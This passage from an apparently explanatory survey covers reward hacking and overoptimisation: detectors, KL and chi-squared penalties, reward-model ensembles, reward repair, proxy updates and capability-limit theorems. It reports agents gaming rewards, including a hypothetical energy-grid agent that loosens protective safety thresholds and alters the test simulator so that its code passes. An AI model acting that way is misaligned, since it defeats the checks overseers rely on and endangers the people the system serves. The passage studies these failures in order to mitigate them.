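The independent measure is the most informative of the three, but it takes the most human time. To tell a 60% preference rate from a 57% one with reasonable confidence, a team needs about 2,000 comparisons for each version of the policy. With 200 comparisons, it can reliably detect only falls of about ten percentage points or more.

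### Sudden shifts and how well detectors find them

Occasional checks work best if quality declines gradually. In simulations, Pan and colleagues found that the true reward fell suddenly between smaller and larger policy networks for four of the nine faulty proxies. They call these shifts *phase transitions* and warn that extrapolating from smaller policies would not have predicted them. Each policy was trained separately, so the results don't show how abruptly a single policy changes during a run.

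The researchers then tested whether a program could spot the bad policies without access to the true reward. They collected 74 policies for five combinations of task and faulty proxy. One researcher labelled each policy as acceptable or problematic based on its true reward, and the team left out ambiguous cases. Each detector also received a trusted policy with a small or medium-sized network and acceptable but not outstanding performance.

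A detector runs the suspect policy and, at regular intervals, compares its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same state. It measures the difference with one of two standard measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. The detector's score is either the average difference over the run or the range between the smallest and largest differences. The table gives the probability that a detector scores a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, which would be 50% for guessing.

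| Task and error in the proxy | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weight | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, wrong scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, wrong concept | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weight | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

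Every detector scores below 60% on at least one task, so designers would have to know in advance which one to use. The range worked best in the epidemic, perhaps because the problematic policies differed from the trusted one mainly at a few moments, when they imposed restrictions early. An average over the whole run would dilute this difference. The samples are also small. The epidemic test had 13 policies, so 88.1% means the detector ordered 37 of 42 pairs correctly.

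These detectors respond to any departure from a mediocre policy, so they can also flag a real improvement. Pan and colleagues suggest that designers could use a detector in the training objective to discourage bad behaviour, but training would then optimise the policy against the detector, which would have to remain accurate under that optimisation.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

The usual safeguard in language model training subtracts a charge for drift from each reply's reward:

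R′(x) = R(x) − τ log(π(x)/π₀(x)).

Here π(x) is the reply's probability under the current policy and π₀(x) is its probability under the starting policy. A reply that has become ten times as likely receives a penalty of 2.3τ. The average penalty over the current policy's replies is τ times the KL divergence of the current policy from the starting policy.

Gao and colleagues varied this penalty in runs where the policy and the reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. At any given divergence, a penalised policy had a higher proxy reward but no measurable gain in gold reward. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against divergence, so it affected gold reward in the same way as stopping the run early. The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

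PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, which slows the drift from the starting policy. This indirect limit seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues could not explain why.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) reports similar experiments with open models, including some in which a quarter of the preference labels were reversed to imitate disagreement between annotators. With a single reward model and noisy labels, overoptimisation disappeared only when the KL penalty weight τ reached 0.2, and the final gold reward was then significantly lower than with a weaker penalty. If a KL penalty works like early stopping, a penalty this strong stops the policy well before its gold reward peaks.

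In actual early stopping, a team saves the policy at intervals and keeps the version with the best independent score. In Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing experiments, this would have avoided the late fall in ratings, but they could identify the best version only because they had a gold judge. A team without one depends on human comparisons. A KL penalty has the advantage of restraining the policy between those checks.

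In robotics, a policy can learn to exploit the penalty on drift itself. Tien and colleagues wanted to keep the robot's states and actions close to those in the reward model's training data, but had no formula for the probability of each state-action pair. They instead trained a classifier to distinguish the recorded behaviour from that of a policy trained on the learned reward, and used its output to estimate the divergence between the two. They then trained new policies on the learned reward minus this estimate, weighted by values from 0.01 to 10.

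The penalty didn't help at any strength, and the policies became even worse. The researchers concluded that the classifier had given the policy another function to exploit. They had kept the classifier fixed during policy training, so it could misclassify new kinds of behaviour as familiar. A chatbot's KL penalty avoids this problem because the program can calculate the probabilities from both the current and original models exactly. The result is therefore evidence against fixed, learned penalties rather than all penalties on drift, and the researchers expect that other versions could work.

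### Penalising changes in the situations visited

A penalty on changed actions can misjudge how much a robot's behaviour has changed. Turning left instead of right at one junction changes a single action, but the coffee robot then spends the rest of the trip in a different part of the building. Jittery wheels change thousands of actions, even though the robot still visits the same places.

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan compare penalties on actions with penalties on *occupancy*, which is the share of time a policy spends in each state, or in each combination of state and action. They also compare the KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*:

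χ² = Σ (p − q)²/q,

where p is the new policy's share of time in a situation and q is the starting policy's. The two divergences treat rare situations very differently. Suppose the coffee robot used to block the lift 0.1% of the time and now does so all the time. The KL divergence is 6.9 and the chi-squared divergence is 999. If it used to block the lift one time in a million, the KL divergence only doubles to 13.8, while the chi-squared divergence rises to about a million.

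A short calculation shows how this can protect the true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the starting policy's behaviour, and put both rewards on a scale where their mean is 0 and their variance is 1. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward, plus a leftover with a variance of 1 − ρ² that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average leftover by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Therefore, if ρ is positive,

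gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ.

Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of ρ = 0.8 under the starting policy, and the trained policy's χ² divergence from that policy is 1. A proxy gain of 1 standard deviation then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 standard deviations. If training maximises the proxy gain minus √((1 − ρ²)χ²), the best policy cannot have a lower true reward than the starting policy, because keeping the starting policy scores zero. Designers need to know ρ or a lower bound on it. A limit on the KL divergence gives no such guarantee.

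*Correlated Proxies* reports one set of results for 14 strengths of KL penalty. The best true reward was −12.2 with a penalty on actions and −10.2 with a penalty on the states visited. Stronger action penalties kept the reward between −12.2 and −12.4 with hardly any variation, as expected of a policy held close to its starting point. When the penalties were weak, however, penalizing states usually worked worse than penalizing actions.

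In another set, with a chi-squared penalty at a strength of 0.01, the reward was −84.7 when the penalty applied to actions, −72.8 for states and −47.5 for states and actions together. This comparison is less conclusive because the same strength may suit one kind of penalty better than another. Occupancy is also harder to measure than action probabilities, and designers usually have to estimate it with a classifier. The failure that Tien and colleagues found suggests they should keep updating the classifier as the policy changes.

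### Cautious scores from several reward models

Instead of limiting how far the policy moves, designers can make the reward less generous where it is uncertain. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, each with a different random starting point for the final layer and a different order of the data. They combined the five scores in three ways:

- **Mean:** the average score.
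- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose all five models score delivering coffee at 0.8, while one scores blocking the lift at 5 and the other four score it at 0. The mean score for blocking the lift is 1, so a policy trained on the mean blocks the lift. The worst-case score for blocking the lift is 0. The variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the uncertainty-weighted score is −1. Delivering coffee scores 0.8 on both of these measures, so a policy trained on either one delivers the coffee.

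The main experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion and a gold reward model with 7 billion. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, neither cautious score led to overoptimisation. The final gold reward was about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The mean score led to overoptimisation with the noisy labels.

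With PPO, the ensemble's cautious scores reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with τ = 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, prevented it with no notable loss of performance. Ensembles also helped when the reward models were larger or were trained on more data, so designers can combine all these measures.

An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree about it. All five models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same comparisons, so they may share biases from both. If no recording shows a spoon behind the patient's head, every model may learn that a spoon further back is better. The label errors in the experiment were also random, whereas real annotators can make the same mistake.

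Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, adds disagreement between people to disagreement between models. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)).

Here μ is the action's average estimated return across several value functions, σₘ is the standard deviation of those estimates, and σₕ is the standard deviation of the annotators' scores. α and β weight the two kinds of disagreement. If μ is 8, λ is 2 and the weighted disagreement is 1.5, the action scores 8/4 = 2, so the agent prefers an action with an average estimated return of 5 and no disagreement.

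The formula can wrongly favor uncertain actions when returns are negative. With the same disagreement, an action worth −8 scores −2 and ranks above an action worth −5 with no disagreement. Singha proves that more uncertainty lowers an action's score only when μ is positive.

In a small gridworld with a trap that raised the observed reward but lowered the true one, an ordinary learning agent visited the trap about 16 times per episode. An agent that discounted its reward score for uncertainty almost never did. Its true return was still poor, at −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the ordinary agent. An agent that measured uncertainty but did not use it to discount the score visited the trap 13.5 times per episode. Discounting only for disagreement between models reduced this to 4, and discounting only for disagreement between annotators reduced it to 9.

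These results are weak evidence that the method would work with real people. The annotators were simulated and designed to disagree about the traps, so their disagreement showed the agent where the traps were. The paper's figures also conflict. Its main result, a 93.6% reduction in trap visits, comes from a 10-by-10 grid where visits over the last 100 episodes fell from about 4,290 to 274. Elsewhere the paper gives these counts as 141 and 10 for the same grid size and period. It also reports a gap of 3.2 between the discounting agent's observed and true returns, but the returns it lists, 9.1 and −4.0, are 13.1 apart.

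### Fresh comparisons of the current policy

Penalties and cautious scores don't correct the reward model's errors. Correcting them requires new information, and the most direct source is comparisons of the current policy's behaviour. These are more useful than extra comparisons of old behaviour because, as Ackermann and colleagues show, when a reward class doesn't contain the true reward, the best approximation within that class changes as the policy changes.

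In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues alternated between updating a reward model and updating the policy trained on it. They first fitted the reward model to their recordings and trained the policy. They then sampled ten attempts from the policy and labelled every pair of new attempts, as well as every pair of a new attempt and an old one. They added these labels to the data, updated the reward model for ten passes and the policy for 100 iterations, and repeated the cycle 50 times.

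The reward models still made very few errors on test comparisons, but policies trained on them performed poorly. Perhaps each round removed one exploit and the policy found another, or perhaps ten attempts were too few to outweigh the older data. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, but it does show that designers can't assume a reward is correct just because they keep updating it.

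### Repairing a hand-written reward

Designers who already have a reasonable hand-written proxy may not need to learn a whole reward from comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the proxy and learn a correction:

repaired reward = proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′),

where g is a neural network that starts at zero. The method also needs a reference policy, such as a simple set of rules or an older policy, which doesn't have to perform well. Each round has four steps:

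1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Collect attempts from this policy and from the reference policy.
3. Ask people to compare attempts from the two policies.
4. Refit g to all the comparisons so far.

Suppose the coffee robot's proxy wrongly rewards holding a full cup. The trained policy keeps the cup and earns a proxy return of 100. The reference policy delivers slowly and earns 40, but staff prefer it. The correction could agree with the staff either by raising the return for the slow delivery or by lowering the return for keeping the cup. An ordinary preference loss doesn't specify which, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two terms:

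loss = preference loss + λ₁ × (average g² on pairs the proxy ranks correctly) + λ₂ × (average g² on the preferred attempt in pairs it ranks wrongly).

In both added terms, g is the total correction over an attempt. The λ₁ term discourages changes where the proxy already ranks attempts as people do. The λ₂ term discourages raising the return for the slow delivery, so the correction mostly lowers the return for keeping the cup. This suits proxies that assign too much reward, which the researchers consider the usual cause of reward hacking. The λ₁ term can also preserve mistakes, since a proxy may rank two attempts correctly for the wrong reason. The method therefore reduces λ₁ and λ₂ over the rounds, so that the comparisons can eventually outweigh both assumptions.

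On the reward-hacking tasks from Pan and colleagues, the method matched or outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and fitting the same kind of correction with the ordinary loss. It also needed substantially fewer comparisons to produce good policies. The preferences in these experiments came from a Bradley–Terry model of the true reward, so they contained random mistakes but not the systematic ones people make.

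Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove an upper bound on total regret for a version of the method with extra exploration, in small environments where the true return is linear in known features. The bound is the same, up to constants, as that of an earlier method that learns from scratch, so the evidence that the method needs fewer comparisons comes from experiments.

### Regular updates to an incomplete proxy

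Even if no single proxy can include everything that matters, designers can change what it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising an incomplete proxy can cause unlimited harm if the proxy stays fixed, but that regular updates can make it useful.

Their rule depends on each attribute's *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained from a small increase divided by the resources it uses. In their content-recommendation example, utility is the sum of four attributes and resource use is the sum of their squares, so an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). When advertising revenue and engagement are at 2 and diversity and well-being are at 6, the sensitivities are 1/4 for the first two and 1/12 for the others, so a proxy limited to two attributes should contain revenue and engagement.

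An increase in such a proxy is certain to increase true utility if these conditions hold:

- The proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities and values them as the true utility does while the omitted attributes stay at their current levels.
- The system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the ones in the proxy.
- Utility is smooth and doesn't gain more from each further unit of an attribute, and the resource limit is smooth and convex.
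- The system moves slowly enough that the sensitivities don't change much before the next update.

An inefficient system might destroy diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, and the only plan that guarantees no loss is to switch it off immediately. Even with an efficient system, the guarantee against loss ends when the most sensitive omitted attribute becomes as sensitive as the least sensitive one in the proxy. In the example, this happens when all four attributes reach 5. That is the best possible state, so designers who stop there avoid the later fall in utility.

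Another option is to make the system hold every omitted attribute constant. Revenue and engagement then stop at about 3.7, while diversity and well-being stay at 6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining this restriction with regular updates to the proxy leads to the best possible state if each proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes. Starting from 3.7 and 6, one round with revenue and diversity in the proxy brings both to 5, and a second round with engagement and well-being brings those two to 5 as well.

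In practice, the second round requires designers to measure community well-being, which was originally too hard to measure. Designers also have to judge which attributes currently matter most, and they have difficulty stopping a system from affecting things that nobody has listed. The proof also assumes that the system never interferes with the designers' ability to update its proxy or switch it off.

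### An argument for limiting capability

Updates come too late if an agent causes a catastrophe before the next one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues study a reward that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent's average performance is to be safe:

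information ≥ (1/p) × D(v, u).

The threshold v is the lowest average true reward that counts as safe. The number u, which is close to zero, is the average true reward plus half the standard deviation when an agent optimises a reward unrelated to the true one. D(v, u) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability u. The number p is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments that might be real.

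The factor 1/p appears because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Describing one good outcome isn't enough if the agent probably can't reach it, so the proxy has to include a good choice for each of roughly 1/p groups of outcomes. Each choice takes about D(v, u) bits to specify.

Suppose v is 0.5, u is 0.001 and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A comparison between two attempts supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 4 billion comparisons. However, 4 billion bits is only half a gigabyte. Large language models are trained on far more text than that, and some of that text contains information about what people want.

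Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers, using the example of a coding agent that manages an energy grid, where an outcome is the complete record of future requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. The formula gives terabytes per outcome only if u is extremely small, so whether the limit is prohibitive depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are.

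The energy example also shows how a reasonable reward could fail. If the reward penalizes power cuts, the agent can reduce them by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. If the reward also requires the code to pass simulated tests, the agent can alter the simulator. Designers can rule out each trick once they know about it, but there may be too many to list in advance.

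The theorem assumes that the agent is perfectly informed and optimises perfectly. It also assumes that each outcome's true reward is independent of every other outcome's reward and of which outcomes are attainable. Generalisation is impossible under this independence assumption, because learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about any other blackout. Real reward models do generalise, though imperfectly.

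Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and the agent generalises perfectly within each group. The limit now depends on how attainable a group is, not a single outcome. They argue that this need not help, because if similar outcomes are all possible or all impossible together, a group is no more attainable than any of its members. But this argument is weaker if the groups are broad. If "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" were one group that a capable agent could nearly always reach, p would be close to 1 and the required information would shrink to D(v, u).

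The theorem no longer applies if designers make certain other changes. They can keep learning what people want while the agent acts, let the agent ask when it is uncertain, or reward actions instead of outcomes, as when an AI system learns to imitate people. Marklund and colleagues consider continued learning a promising alternative to limiting capability, but do not settle when it would prevent a catastrophe.

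They also prove a positive result about limits. Suppose the agent chooses its policy by maximising

λ × proxy reward − KL divergence from a harmless, uninformed policy,

where a smaller λ means weaker optimisation. For any positive amount of information, however small, there is some proxy containing no more than that amount, and some λ, with which the agent does better than the best uninformed policy. The only condition is that some of the equally promising uninformed policies may turn out better than others. This objective has the same form as the KL penalty in language model training, so the result supports limiting drift even when the reward is very incomplete.

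The theorem shows that some proxy works with some penalty, but not how to find that proxy or the right λ. This is compatible with Fluri and colleagues' proof that a KL penalty can fail, because they show that a given penalty can fail with other proxies, even ones with small average errors. Tightening the limit also prevents some of the good that a more capable agent could do.

Many current systems run with fixed parameters after deployment, so they don't explicitly optimise a reward while people use them. Some researchers worry that such systems may still act as if they were pursuing a reward, according to Marklund and colleagues, who leave the conditions under which a fixed system is safe to future work.
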